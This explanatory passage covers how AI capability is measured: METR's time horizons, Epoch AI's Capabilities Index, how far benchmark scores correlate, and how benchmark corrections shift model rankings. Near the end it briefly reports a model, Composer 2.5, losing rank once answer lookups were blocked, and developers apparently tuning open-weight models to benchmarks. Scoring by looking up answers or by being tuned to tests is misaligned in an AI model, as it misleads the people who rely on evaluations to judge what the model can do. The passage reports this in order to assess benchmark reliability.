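A point on the ECI has no everyday meaning, whereas METR's *time horizon* is measured in human working time. METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve like the ECI's, using the logarithm of the human time as the measure of difficulty. The time horizon is the task length at which the model's expected success rate is 50%.

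If a model had a four-hour horizon and its log-odds of success fell by 0.6 each time the task length doubled, it would complete about 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% on tasks of about 48 minutes. Someone who handed the model half a day's work couldn't rely on the result, because it would fail about half of four-hour tasks. The four hours refer to how long the task takes a person, and the model may finish much faster.

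METR put GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours in August 2025. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the horizon. Fable 5.2 scores 24 points above GPT-5, or 4.8 doublings, which would make its horizon about 28 times as long, or a little over 60 hours. This is only a projection, since the relationship may have changed, and an error of three ECI points would multiply or divide the result by 1.5.

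Horizons this long are also hard to measure directly, because METR needs enough tasks that take a person a week or more, and reliable human times for them. Its tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic grading, so they are tidier than much real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The two models in the title have the highest ECI scores, but none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

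### Whether there is a single ability

A single score for overall ability makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI checked this on 17 benchmarks by comparing, for each pair, the rankings of the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories, although Epoch AI's description of its method swaps the last two figures.

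These correlations are fairly high, but much of the agreement could come from progress over time. A model from 2026 will beat one from 2023 on almost any test, whatever their particular strengths. For example, suppose there are four generations of three models, and each generation beats the previous one at everything. Even if the coding ranking within each generation is the reverse of the mathematics ranking, the rank correlation between the two skills across all twelve models would be 0.89. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem, and also that some of its correlations come from as few as five models.

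A general index is therefore more useful for tracking progress over several years than for choosing between models released in the same month. For that choice, Epoch AI also calculates separate ECI values for mathematics and software engineering. A mathematics ECI of 170 means that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170.

Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Its general score of 166 does not show this difference, so someone who chose a coding model by the general index would have picked Astra over Fable 5.1. Such uneven profiles can persist for years. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Anthropic's models were relatively strong in software engineering and weak in mathematics,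 although the mathematics gap had nearly closed in Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Fable 5.1 scores three points higher than Astra on two outside measures of coding, the software ECI and Artificial Analysis's coding index, which use different scales. In OpenAI's launch table, by contrast, Astra was ahead on every row the two models shared. The gaps on the outside measures are small enough to consider the two models close in coding. The evidence that Astra leads in mathematics is stronger.

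### When a correction changes a ranking

Correcting a benchmark can change a ranking, depending on the size of the lead and which items change. Removing one item can reduce a model's lead by at most one correct answer. Regrading one item can reduce it by two, if the leader's answer was wrongly marked correct and its rival's was wrongly marked incorrect.

DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so a fault in one could put Gemini 3.8 Flash ahead of Astra in OpenAI's table. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 6.7 points on the same benchmark, or between seven and eight tasks. At least four tasks would have to change to reverse that lead, and probably many more, because most corrections affect both models in the same way. For the same reason, the order of models changed little after large corrections to FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

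Rankings are less reliable when a fault helps some models more than others. For example, Composer 2.5 fell below Claude Opus 4.6 when lookups were blocked. Combining many benchmarks limits the damage from a fault in one of them, but not from a bias that affects many. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the ECI makes these models look closer to the leading closed models than they are.
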